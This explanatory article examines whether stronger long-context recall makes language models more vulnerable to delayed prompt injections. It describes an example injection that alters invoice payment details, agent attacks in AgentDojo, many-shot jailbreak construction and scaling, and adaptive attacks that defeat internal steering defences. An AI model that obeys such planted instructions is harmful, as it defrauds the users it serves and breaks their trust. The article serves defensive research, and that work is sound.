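# Does stronger long-context recall make language models more exposed to delayed instructions?

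## Long-context recall and planted instructions: what they are and how they are measured

Long-context recall is how reliably a large language model uses a given passage from far back in the text it is working on. Developers want more of it because people now give models whole books, code repositories and months of correspondence. Some of that text comes from strangers, who can plant instructions in it. A model that can still use page 3 while it works on page 300 can also use instructions planted on page 3. Whether better recall makes models easier to attack depends a good deal on what one means by recall.

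Suppose a user asks an assistant to read a supplier's proposal. In the middle of it, the supplier has instructed AI systems to alter the payment details if the user ever asks for an invoice. The user doesn't notice. For the next forty turns, the conversation is about other things and the assistant behaves normally. Then the user asks for an invoice. If the assistant alters the payment details, the supplier's instruction has worked after a delay of forty turns.

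The supplier's line is a delayed instruction, which is planted text meant to take effect later. The request for the invoice is its trigger, and the amount of text (or number of turns) between the line and the request is the distance. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of transcripts for testing the safety of agents (models that act through software tools), has long cases with the same structure. A setup episode establishes something reusable, such as a permission or a tool's output, and a later episode depends on it. The safe and unsafe versions of each case share that history and differ only at the delayed step.

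*Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a delayed instruction that comes from the user, who asks an agent to share some slides after approval. The agent should not share them during the discussion of revisions that follows. When the approval notice arrives, it should send them once, without a second request. As in the supplier's case, the agent has to remember a condition and an action, then act when it recognises the condition. The two cases differ in who wrote the instruction and whether the user wants it carried out. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by making a model bad at all delayed instructions, because users give them too.

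### Tokens, windows and attention

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Ada-LEval* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2024) describes a model's context window as the number of tokens it can process at once. In a session, the developer's standing rules, the user's messages, the model's replies, and any document or web page the model has opened all share this window. When a long session fills it, many products replace the older text with a summary, which engineers call compaction. Planted text survives compaction only if the summary includes it.

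Attention is the mechanism that connects one token in the window to another. For the token it is currently processing, the model computes a query vector *q*. Every token up to that point has a key vector *k* and a value vector *v*. The dot product of the query with a key gives a match score, and the model converts the scores into weights that sum to one:

weight of token *j* = exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σᵢ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*)

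Here *d* is the length of the vectors. The result is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight, and a real model does this many times in parallel in each layer. A passage a hundred thousand tokens back can therefore affect the next word only if some query matches its keys, or if tokens in between have already picked up its content. *UNREAL* (2026) used the keys and queries to search a long text. It cut the text into chunks, averaged the keys within each chunk and the queries across the words of a question, and ranked the chunks by dot product, so it needs a question to start from.

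Attention also lets a model learn a task from examples in its input, with no further training, which is called in-context learning. *ATLAS* (2026), a suite of long-context tests, includes a test of this that gives the model a large block of labelled examples and then a new case to label.

The size of a model's context window limits how much text a user can put in, but it is a poor guide to how well the model can use that text. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) compared models with windows from 300,000 to 10 million tokens. On questions that required combining documents, in inputs of about 128,000 words, Llama 4 Scout scored 0.47 with a 10-million-token window, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.70 with a window a tenth of that size.

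### Who plants the text, and what it contains

In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, a third party attacks the user by placing instructions in content the model will read, such as a web page or an email, so that the model follows them instead of the user's. The supplier's line is a prompt injection. The two attacks call for different defences. A jailbreak usually aims at output that is objectionable whoever asks for it, so a model can refuse on the content alone. Altering payment details is an ordinary office task, and is an attack here only because of where the instruction came from. A model that can no longer identify that source cannot distinguish the attack from a legitimate request.

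Planted text can be a set of examples or a false fact instead of a command. In many-shot jailbreaking, the attacker fills a long prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and the model continues the pattern through in-context learning. An attacker can also plant a false fact, such as a wrong telephone number, which the model later repeats as true to someone who needs it. Commands require an extra step, adoption, in which the model treats the recalled text as a command to follow rather than as information. For example, a model can recall the supplier's line word for word and warn the user about it instead of following it.

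Researchers usually score attacks by attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's goal is achieved. If 12 runs out of 200 end with altered payment details, the rate is 6%. Delayed instructions need a stricter count, because a model that obeys as soon as it reads the document has not shown any delay. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of conditional injections, therefore separately counts the cases in which the injection has no effect on the first turn and works only when the trigger arrives on the second. For comparison, it also tests the same malicious goal as an unconditional command over the same two turns.

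A low attack success rate is harder to interpret than a high one. The model may have failed to recall the instruction, recalled it and declined to follow it, or tried to follow it and failed, and the rate does not distinguish between these cases.

### What the retrieval tests measure

The oldest and simplest test is the needle in a haystack. The tester inserts one sentence at a chosen depth in a long stretch of irrelevant text, then adds a question at the end that only this sentence answers. Repeating this over many lengths and depths gives a grid of results. A score of 98% means that the model produced the hidden detail in 98% of placements. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* reports that GPT‑4.1 retrieves the needle at every position in a million-token context. That is an achievement at this length, but the task is easy because there is only one target and, in the usual versions,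 the question repeats some of its words.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) made the test harder, with 13 tasks in four groups. Retrieval tasks vary the type and number of needles. Multi-hop tracing requires following a chain of references through the text, and aggregation requires collecting information from all over it. Question-answering tasks mix the passages that contain the answer with enough distracting passages to reach the desired length. A RULER score is accuracy on these tasks at a stated length, so the useful output is a curve of accuracy against length. All 17 models in the original study advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, and nearly all had almost perfect needle scores, but only half still performed satisfactorily at 32,000 tokens.

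Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) tests whether a model can tell near-identical requests and their responses apart. The input is a long synthetic conversation in which a user keeps asking for short pieces of writing, such as a poem about tapirs or a riddle about cars. Some requests are repeated word for word; in the version OpenAI released, the same request appears two, four or eight times. The conversation also includes similar requests, such as a short story about tapirs or a poem about frogs. At the end, the tester asks for, say, the second poem about tapirs, preceded by a random string of characters. Every poem about tapirs matches the topic equally well, so the model also has to keep track of their order.

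Mai and Attia explain that in MRCR, an answer without the random string scores zero, and any other answer scores by its textual similarity to the right piece of writing. A wrong poem that shares some phrasing with the right one can therefore get partial credit, so an average of 0.8 doesn't mean the model was right 80% of the time.

*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) removes the help that models get from words shared between the question and the needle. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle places Yuki's home next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. The two have no distinctive word in common, so the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden and make that connection while searching. The *NoLiMa* data release defines a model's base score as its accuracy on inputs of up to 1,000 tokens,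 and its effective length as the longest input at which it keeps at least 85% of that score. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a window of 2 million tokens and an effective length of 2,000.

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models that Modarressi and colleagues tested scored below half of their short-input accuracy. They attribute the drop to the attention mechanism, which has more trouble finding the right passage in a long input when the passage has no literal match with the question. An experiment in *UNREAL* fits that explanation. Distracting passages that a search system had selected as relevant to the question lowered NoLiMa scores more than the same number of random passages.

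Most current models score above 98% on single-needle tests, according to the *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026). Small models still score poorly on NoLiMa. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that one model with 4 billion parameters drops from 30.6% at 4,000 tokens to 4.0% at 32,000.

### Cued and unprompted recall

All of these tests measure cued recall, because they end with a question or task that depends on the earlier text. The model can tell from the question that something earlier matters, and it has at least a topic to search for. The assistant in the opening example gets no cue of that kind, since the user asks for an invoice without asking whether any document mentioned invoices. The supplier's line works only if the model applies it unprompted.

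In people, psychologists call this ability prospective memory, which is remembering to do something when the moment comes. Retrospective memory is recalling the past when someone asks about it. Several groups tested language models for prospective memory in 2026, and *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of recall on the same conversations. In these, the user mentions something early on, for instance that a cello is in the trunk of the taxi. After some unrelated turns, the user says they have arrived, and a good assistant would mention the cello. The cued version adds a direct question about where the cello is to the same conversation.

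When asked the question, GPT-4o answered correctly at least 98% of the time at lengths up to 100,000 tokens. Without the question, it gave the reminder in over 90% of conversations when the context held little besides the fact and the trigger, but in under 40% at 100,000 tokens. Much of that drop had already occurred in the benchmark's ordinary conversations, which average only 2,500 tokens and in which GPT-4o gave the reminder 63% of the time. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on cued recall and still miss most chances to give the reminder unprompted on the same input.

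Since the model could answer the question, it still had access to the fact. Two other studies also suggest that a model can have information available without using it. *We Are What We Remember* (Jia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether role-playing chatbots' replies reflected shared history when it mattered. Even when the researchers put the relevant memory into the model's input, the reply reflected it in only 50.65% of cases. The study used character dialogue and had another model judge the replies, so the exact figure won't carry over to an office assistant.

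*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (Mittal, 2026) tested three models on formatting rules, which a program can check, using mostly short prompts. Adding another task cut compliance by 2 to 21%. Compliance fell most for rules that applied at the end of the response, by up to 50% (on only six prompts per type of rule), and barely fell for a ban on commas, which applies at every word. Stating the rule prominently and adding a reminder at the end of the prompt, which is itself a cue, brought compliance back to between 90 and 100%.

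*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests whether agents carry out deferred tasks when they are due and avoid acting when they are not. Agents go through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 deferred tasks and 74 decoys. Some tasks fall due at a set time and others after an event, and some become visible only if the agent checks a clock or an inbox. The score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of correct actions, FP the number of actions that were not due, and FN the number of missed actions. GPT-5.4 reached 79.1% in its best configuration. The best configuration across all eight models averaged 65.1%, and agents using it carried out only half of the tasks that ran from one day to a later one. Prompting agents to check for news every 30 simulated minutes helped them catch hidden events, but these agents also took more than twice as many wrong actions as agents without the prompts.

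Ordinary memory tools can have the same side effect. When Bei and colleagues ran a small Claude Haiku model on PM-Bench, one conventional memory system raised the model's hit rate from 48% to 60% and its false-alarm rate from 58% to 84%. A separate record of what is still pending helps more. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped*, used ordinary program code to keep such a record, and DeepSeek-Chat scored 82.9%. A very small model, Gemma-E2B, rose from 4.2% to 66.2%, while none of seven systems for retrieving past information had raised it above 6.6%. An agent's exposure to delayed instructions may thus depend as much on the software around the model as on the model itself, particularly on whether that software will record an intention that came from a supplier's proposal.

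The gap between cued and unprompted recall varies, and there are reasons to expect it to be smaller for planted commands than the GPT-4o figures suggest, partly because newer models do better. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 gave 98% of the due reminders in Zhang and colleagues' ordinary conversations and 93% at 40,000 tokens, while GPT-4.1 fell from 73% to 51%. But part of GPT-5.2's higher score comes from giving reminders indiscriminately, since it responded correctly in only 44% of conversations where the danger had already passed.

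The wording of the earlier passage matters even more. The user with the cello never asks for a reminder, whereas a delayed instruction spells out what to do and when. Zhang and colleagues tested this difference on GPT-4.1 by adding an explicit request, such as asking for a heads-up, to the original remark. They also varied whether the trigger came alone or together with some other request that the model had to deal with. These are the percentages of correct interventions at 40,000 tokens:

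| Type of task | Trigger alone, no explicit request | Trigger alone, explicit request | Trigger plus other work, no explicit request | Trigger plus other work, explicit request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a changed situation (the cello) | 31.5 | 80.6 | 13.0 | 40.7 |
| Deadlines and times | 25.9 | 58.0 | 15.4 | 32.9 |
| Rules, such as if-then conditions | 90.2 | 98.5 | 57.1 | 83.5 |
| Resuming an interrupted task | 73.2 | 89.3 | 0.0 | 23.2 |

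Rules are the closest row to a delayed instruction, and they have the highest figures in every column. The researchers' explanation is that a rule's trigger usually repeats words from the rule, so the attention mechanism can match the two, much as it matches the question to the needle in a needle test. The supplier's line also shares words with its trigger, since it mentions invoices and the user later asks for one. But the user's request also gives the model a task to do, so the last two columns are probably more realistic.

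Even newer models don't always follow explicit requests, including over short distances. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) records a conversation in which GPT-5.4 recommended $349 headphones eight turns after being told never to recommend anything above $50. All of these experiments tested rules the model was supposed to follow, but a model that remembers a supplier's rule just as well may still decline to follow it.

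## The theoretical argument, and what studies of model internals say about it

Four things have to happen before the supplier's line alters an invoice. The line must still be in the context when the user asks for the invoice. The model must recall it at that moment, adopt it as a command, and carry the command out without a refusal or a check stopping it. The chance of all four is a product:

success = *K* × *R* × *A* × *E*

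*K* is the chance that the planted text is still in the context when the trigger arrives. *R* is the chance that the model then recalls the text unprompted, *A* is the chance that it adopts the text as a command, and *E* is the chance that it carries the command out. Each probability after *K* is conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the formula does not require the steps to be independent.

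In theory, better recall makes models more exposed because success is proportional to *R*. This is true if *A* and *E* stay the same, but they may change. *K* is assumed to be 1 in all the rows below.

| Case | *R* | *A* | *E* | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10% |
| Better recall, nothing else changed | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 18% |
| Better recall, and training that stops more bad actions | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.6% |
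| Better recall, including of where the text came from | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 9% |

In the third case, the model recalls the line almost twice as often as the original model, but the attack succeeds about a third as often. Raising *R* from 0.5 to 0.9 leaves the success rate unchanged if *A* × *E* falls from 0.20 to 0.11.

In the fourth case, better recall itself lowers *A*. Suppose the model adopts the line 10% of the time when it also recalls that the line came from a supplier's document, and 60% of the time when it doesn't. If it recalls the source in 40% of cases, *A* is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.40, but if it recalls the source in 80% of cases, *A* falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.20. Recall can lower *E* in a similar way. A developer's rule that the user must confirm any change to payment details usually sits at the start of the context, further back than the supplier's line, and it protects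 the user only if the model recalls it when the invoice comes up.

Improving recall also matters less when recall is already high. Perfect recall can multiply an attack's success rate by at most 1/*R*, which is 2 when *R* is 0.5 but only 1.11 when *R* is 0.9. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 83.5% for explicitly requested rules means that GPT-4.1 recalled them at least that often at 40,000 tokens. For planted text that is equally easy to recall, perfect recall would therefore increase success by at most a fifth. The increase could be much larger at distances where models still forget most of what they read, because raising *R* from 0.05 to 0.5 makes an attack ten times as likely to succeed.

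### What the chain predicts

If *K*, *A* and *E* don't change with distance, the attack success rate at distance *d* divided by the rate at distance zero equals *R*(*d*)/*R*(0). Attacks should therefore succeed less often at longer distances only where recall is worse.

Attack success should also fall more slowly with distance in models with better recall. If one model's recall drops from 0.9 to 0.3 over a given distance, its attack success rate should drop by two thirds, while a model whose recall drops from 0.95 to 0.85 should have a drop of about a tenth. The second model may still have a lower attack success rate at every distance if it seldom adopts planted commands, so comparing overall attack rates would not show the effect of recall.

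Finally, better recall should barely increase exposure where adoption is near zero. With *A* = 0.01, a model with perfect recall obeys a delayed instruction at most 1% of the time.

This chain of steps best describes planted commands. Planted examples can affect a model's output without the model adopting them as instructions, and in many-shot jailbreaking their effect follows a power law in the number of examples.

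This argument depends on recall and adoption being separable. If a model more or less automatically obeyed any command it recalled, *A* would stay near 1, and developers could protect users only by making recall worse. People can obviously remember an order without following it. Researchers have started to study the internals of language models to test whether they can do the same.

### How a model finds earlier text

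An attention head is one of the parallel attention calculations in a layer, with its own queries, keys and values. Different heads do different jobs. When the current text matches something earlier, induction heads make the model more likely to repeat what came next on that occasion. Researchers think induction heads are largely responsible for in-context learning, so they probably matter most when an attacker plants a series of examples.

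Retrieval heads are closer to *R*. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, found them by running about 600 needle-in-a-haystack tests on each model. They counted a head as copying a word when the model wrote a word from the needle while the head attended most strongly to that same word in the input. A head's retrieval score is the share of the needle it copies this way. Only about 3 to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head.

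Wu and colleagues tested whether models rely on these retrieval heads for recall by disabling them. With the top 50 disabled, about 5% of all heads, every model scored below 50 on the needle test, while disabling random heads did much less harm. The models still wrote fluent sentences but made up the answer. Disabling retrieval heads also hurt Mistral-7B when it reasoned step by step, but barely affected its answers when it replied directly from what it had learned in training. A model that reasons before acting has to keep retrieving information from its input, including any planted text and any rule against following it.

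A model seems to use the same attention heads for retrieval after developers extend its context window. The heads' retrieval scores in the original and extended versions correlated above 0.8, compared with below 0.1 between unrelated model families. So there is no obvious reason why a longer window should by itself change what the model does with a command it has found. Wu and colleagues didn't test that, since their needles were harmless facts that the model was supposed to repeat.

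Their definition of a retrieval head is also narrow. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the definition covers only word-for-word copying and may miss heads that retrieve by meaning. The supplier's attack needs both kinds of retrieval, because the model has to connect a request for an invoice with an instruction about invoices and then copy the new payment details exactly.

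### Reading a command and acting on it

The most detailed evidence on separability comes from *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026). They asked whether a model internally distinguishes a command it should follow from one it should only read, and whether changing that internal distinction changes the model's behavior. They worked mainly with Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers. As a model processes a token, each layer updates a long vector of numbers, the model's state at that token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some fact off that state without altering the model.

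Yu and colleagues wrote 1,440 prompts in which the same command appeared in two roles. For instance, "Calculate 24 plus 76" was either a request to execute or the text of a note to summarise. They varied the wording and put half of the commands in quotation marks. The probe read the model's state at the last token before the model acted. In the strictest test, the link between quotation marks and role was reversed from the training data, so a probe that relied on quotation marks would fail.

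The measure was AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen instruction higher than a randomly chosen piece of data, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The probes scored 0.924 on Qwen and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B. A classifier given only surface features, such as length, position and punctuation, scored 0.508.

A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may make no use of it. Yu and colleagues therefore also changed the state and watched what happened, a method known as activation patching. They took 100 pairs of prompts, one asking for the weather and one for a calculation, where the model only had to name the right tool. From the weather run they copied a single component of the state into the calculation run:

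*h*′ = *h* + [*d* · (*h*ʷ − *h*)] *d*

Here *h* is the state in the calculation run, *h*ʷ is the state in the weather run, and *d* is a vector of length one that points from the average state for data to the average state for instructions. The patch changes *h* only along this "role direction".

Up to layer 16, the patch never changed the model's choice of tool. At layers 18 to 22, it changed the choice in 82 to 98% of pairs. Copying everything except the role component changed it in only 4 to 7%. In a separate, easier test, a probe could already tell the two roles apart perfectly at layer 4. A command's role is thus readable well before the layers where changing it affects the model's choice, which is what the paper's title refers to.

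In this experiment, both prompts in each pair are genuine user requests, so they differ in the tool they call for but not in their role. If moving the model's state along the role direction still switches the tool, that direction probably carries information about what to do next as well as about the role of the text. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows sensitivity along the direction but does not isolate a difference in role.

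Their tests on actual attacks avoid this problem. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office tasks with software tools and attackers place instructions in what the tools return. They compared matched runs of the same task, one in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction and one in which it resisted. Copying the whole state at layer 20 from obeying runs into resisting runs raised the attack success rate in the resisting runs to 65.4%. Copying it from resisting runs into obeying runs lowered the rate in the obeying runs to 15.2%. Random changes to the resisting runs, or a swap at a different token, gave success rates between 5.6% and 7.5%.

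Next, they averaged the difference between obeying and resisting runs to get a "hijack direction", and reduced the state's component along it in 96 new runs. On Qwen, this lowered the attack success rate from 84.4% to 31.3% when they edited the last token before the action, and to 28.1% when they edited the planted text itself. The same edit at a random token lowered it only to 83.3%. Results on Llama were very similar, and both models still completed about 95% of their ordinary tasks. The edit just before the action is the best evidence here for separability, because the model obeys far less often even though the planted text and the model's processing of it are intact.

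The edits worked only under fairly specific conditions:

- On a larger set of 240 AgentDojo runs, the role direction from the first experiments had almost no effect. The attack success rate went from 34.6% to 33.8%, about the same as with a random direction, while a hijack direction taken from the same type of task brought it down to 21.2%. The signal that the probe reads so well is therefore not, on its own, a handle on obedience in realistic attacks.
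- A direction that worked for instructions in tool outputs did little against instructions in the agent's long-term memory, and the other way round. With a matching direction, attacks through memory fell from 62.4% to 18.5%.
- The fixed direction failed against attackers who adapted to it. On Llama, their success rate was 26.3% without the edit and 27.4% with it.

Two further results bear on delay. After a single edit at layer 24, attacks succeeded in 25.0% of one-step runs but in 84.1% of the 44 runs with three or more steps. Extending the edit to the whole tool output lowered the rate across all runs to 32.3%. Yu and colleagues think the model may be going back to the external content, which stays in the context throughout. If so, a model that declines a planted instruction once has to decline it again at each later action. Probes also identified the source of remembered text less easily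 than that of tool outputs. At layer 8 of Qwen-2.5-7B, a probe tested on unfamiliar prompt formats was right 72% of the time for memory and 100% for tool outputs. An instruction that has been stored in memory may therefore be harder for a model to recognise as coming from an outside source.

Yu and colleagues also compared six models on 480 synthetic prompts:

| Model | Ordinary tasks done correctly | Attack success rate | First layer with a perfect probe |
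|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B | 75% | 32.1% | 2 of 24 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 91.7% | 37.5% | 8 of 28 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 100% | 37.1% | 4 of 36 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 100% | 47.0% | 4 of 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 27.1% | 4 of 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B (compressed to 4 bits) | 100% | 42.5% | 8 of 48 |

Size does not explain the attack rates. They rise unevenly up to the 7B model and then dip, and Llama's rate is well below that of a Qwen model of about the same size. In every model, a probe could identify the role of the text with perfect accuracy within the first third of the layers, so the differences in attack rates must come from something else, such as how each developer trained the model. The scan did not measure long-context recall.

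Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found a similar gap in five models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Most of their attacks came in the user's message and told a customer-service assistant to abandon its role. In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, probes detected the attack with at least 80% accuracy at every layer. The researchers replaced the state at the last token of the prompt with the average state from runs in which the model resisted. This made little difference before layer 19, but at layer 24 it stopped the model from complying with the attack in about 90% of cases.

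One of their checks used prompts on which the model complied in some attempts and resisted in others, even though the input was identical each time. Inserting the average resisting state raised the chance of resistance on these prompts from 57% to 93%, while inserting the average complying state left it almost unchanged at 54%.

The intervention was much less effective on more varied material, reversing at most about 12% of cases in two public collections of attacks. For instructions inside retrieved documents, which are closer to the supplier's line, the average resisting state from the same set of prompts worked no better than a random vector, but states from direct attacks reversed 95.5% of cases in a smaller set of such documents. Wen and colleagues also report that changing a single token's state has weaker effects in agents, reasoning models and models that route each token through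 only some of their parameters. Most people now use these kinds of model, and what determines whether they comply may be spread over many tokens.

Both studies give good evidence that a model can read a command without following it. But most of their prompts were short, with the planted text close to where the model had to act, so *R* was presumably close to 1 throughout. The studies therefore show that *A* can change while *R* stays the same, but not that *A* would stay the same if *R* went up.

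### Where attention goes during an attack

Other studies look at attention itself. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024) measured attention from the last token of the input to the user's original instruction. When the input contained a planted instruction, attention in certain heads shifted from the original instruction to the planted one. This shift, called the distraction effect, was larger for types of attack that succeeded more often.

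They turned this into a detector. They compared 30 harmless sentences with the same sentences plus a simple attack, and selected the attention heads whose attention differed most clearly. In Llama-3-8B, these were about 0.3% of all heads. The focus score is the average attention from these heads to the original instruction, and a low score indicates an attack. On two collections of short inputs, the detector's AUROC was at least 0.97 for all five models tested.

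The pattern did not hold in longer, more realistic inputs. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the detector on AgentDojo, where the planted text sits inside long, structured tool outputs, and its average AUROC was 0.57. In the model they examined most closely, 41.7% of heads attended relatively more to the user's instruction during an attack, the opposite of distraction. A classifier trained on AgentDojo examples, which could use heads that shifted in either direction, reached 0.94. These figures are rough because they come from only 51 AgentDojo samples, but attention evidently still contained a usable signal that differed from the one in short inputs.

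The distraction effect is ambiguous evidence for the chain, because a model has to attend to planted text to recall it, whether it then obeys the text or warns the user about it. The detectors learn to tell whether an attack is present, which doesn't show what makes a model obey one.

### Weakening access to planted text

A more direct test is to reduce a model's access to planted text and see whether it follows the planted instructions less often. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this. Its defence labels each token as trusted or untrusted, with tool outputs normally untrusted. It then multiplies each head's attention to untrusted tokens by a learned factor and rescales the weights to sum to one. Training adjusts only these factors.

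For comparison, they also turned down attention to untrusted tokens by the same amount in every head, with no training. These are the results for GPT-OSS-20B on AgentDojo:

| Attention to tool outputs | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to about a quarter in every head | 11.1% | 60.8% |
| Cut to about a tenth in every head | 1.5% | 50.8% |
| Cut to about 4% in every head | under 0.4% | 22.6% |
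| Adjusted separately for each head | 1.1% | 59.6% |

The uniform cuts resemble a general loss of recall for everything the tools return. Attacks fail more often, but the model also completes fewer of the user's tasks because it can no longer read the material it needs. With separate factors for each head, the model followed the attackers' instructions as rarely as under the second cut and completed almost as many tasks as under the first. It could therefore use untrusted text without following the instructions in it, which is what separability requires.

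It is less clear whether the model still recalled the planted instructions, since it could complete the user's task without them. In another test, GPT-OSS-20B had to summarise emails and flag any planted instructions. The original model flagged 11% of them, and the defended model only 3%. Some of the protection may therefore come from the model noticing fewer planted instructions, which is a lower *R* rather than a lower *A*.

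The training had also increased attention to untrusted text in a minority of heads. When Shilov and colleagues kept only those changes, the model flagged 28% of planted instructions and acted on 0.32%, compared with 0.86% for the original model. The obedience rates are too low for that difference to be reliable, but detection rose substantially. More attention to planted text in these heads made the model better at spotting attacks, with no sign that it obeyed more.

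Something similar holds for guard models, which screen text for harmful content and so act on *E*. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) hid unsafe passages in neutral text and tested 15 guard configurations. The detection rate fell by an average of 50 percentage points as the input grew from about 250 to 32,000 words. In the six guard models they examined internally, the added neutral text drew attention away from the unsafe passage. They then took the heads that consistently picked out unsafe passages and multiplied those heads' attention to the passages by up to eight. Detection rose by 6.4 points, while doing the same in random heads had no benefit. Better recall in a guard model would thus make planted text less likely to succeed, at least where the text is recognisably unsafe, which a change of payment details might not be.

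Studies of jailbreaks have disabled attention heads outright. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports that attack success rose when it disabled some heads, which it links to safety, and fell when it disabled others, which it links to continuing the text. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reduced compliance with jailbreaks by removing selected heads, and most ordinary behaviour was unaffected. Weakening the same kind of heads, rather than removing them, had small and inconsistent effects. Neither study chose its heads for their role in retrieval, and a jailbreak doesn't usually require the model to find the harmful request in someone else's document.

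None of this work disables heads identified as retrieval heads and then measures obedience to planted text. If obedience fell along with needle scores, *R* would be limiting the attacks. If needle scores fell sharply but obedience barely changed, models would be acting on planted commands through a different mechanism from the one needle tests measure. The opposite experiment, strengthening recall within a single model, also looks feasible, since *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) optimises retrieval heads to improve long-context performance.

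## Experiments that add more planted examples: many-shot jailbreaking

During 2023, the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to 10 million. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) showed how an attacker could use the extra room. Each prompt was an invented dialogue full of compliant answers, followed by the attacker's real request. The researchers used a model not trained to refuse harmful requests to write the examples, then shuffled them and sent the whole dialogue as a single message.

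They did most of their tests on Claude 2.0, and some on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 (70B) and Mistral 7B. One set of tasks consisted of malicious requests, where success meant that the model helped. These are the attack success rates for Claude 2.0, in percent:

| Number of examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
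| 32 | 3.9 | 18.4 | 8.2 | 11.7 |
| 64 | 13.7 | 36.7 | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| 128 | 28.9 | 51.2 | 64.5 | 39.8 |
| 205 | 39.1 | 72.7 | 67.6 | 57.4 |

The longest prompts were nearly 70,000 tokens, and the attack's success rate was still rising at that length. A 4,000-token context window would have held only about a dozen of these examples, too few to have much effect.

Other tasks needed fewer examples. When the examples showed an assistant insulting people who had asked harmless questions, Claude 2.0 insulted the user more than half the time after about 8 examples and over 90% of the time after 256. In a yes/no personality test, all five models gave psychopathic answers almost every time once the prompt contained enough examples, usually around 128.

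Part of the team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests. With 128 examples, the attack succeeded 31% of the time against Claude 2.0. The best earlier method that HarmBench's creators had tried on that model succeeded 2% of the time.

### The power law

Attack success rates are uninformative when they are close to zero, as they are in the first row of the table. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that the model assigned to a particular harmful answer, whether or not it went on to give that answer. On all of their tasks, this probability followed a power law:

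average of −log *P* = *C* · *n*^(−α) + *F*

*P* is the probability of the harmful answer and *n* is the number of examples. The left-hand side is large when the answer is unlikely and zero when it is certain. *C* sets how strongly the model resists at the start, and α sets how fast that resistance falls as the attacker adds examples. *F* is a floor, the resistance that would remain however many examples the attacker added. If *F* is zero, the relationship is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with a slope of −α and a height that depends on *C*.

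As an illustration, take α = 0.5, *C* = 6 and *F* = 0. With 4 examples, −log *P* is 6/√4 = 3, so *P* is e⁻³, or about 5%. The table gives the probabilities for more examples, and for a model with twice the initial resistance:

| Number of examples | *P* when *C* = 6 | *P* when *C* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 22% | 5% |
| 64 | 47% | 22% |
| 256 | 69% | 47% |
| 1,024 | 83% | 69% |

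If *C* doubles, the attacker needs four times as many examples to reach the same probability, because √*n* has to double too. More generally, multiplying *C* by *m* multiplies the number of examples needed by *m*^(1/α).

These probabilities resemble attack success rates only when the answer is very short, as in the yes/no personality test. A model will almost never produce the exact words of an answer several paragraphs long, even if it usually complies with different wording. For written answers to malicious requests, −log *P* was in the hundreds. The power law therefore describes how quickly a model's resistance weakens, but measuring success rates requires separate tests.

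### Fine-tuning raised the starting resistance but left the slope alone

Developers teach models to refuse through fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data. Anil and colleagues tracked the power law during fine-tuning, both when the model imitated good answers and when it was rewarded for them. In both cases *C* rose and α did not fall. They then trained models specifically to give harmless replies to many-shot attacks with up to 10 examples, and tested them with up to about 30. Again, a single harmful example became much less effective, but each doubling of the number of examples still reduced the model's resistance by the same proportion.

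How much this protects users depends on the size of the context window. With α = 0.5, a developer who raises *C* fourfold forces the attacker to use 16 times as many examples, and the attack fails if they don't fit in the window. But context windows grew 2,500-fold during 2023, enough to offset a fifty-fold increase in *C*. An attacker can also reduce the number of examples needed by combining them with another kind of jailbreak. The researchers therefore argue that a lasting solution would have to bring α close to zero or raise the floor.

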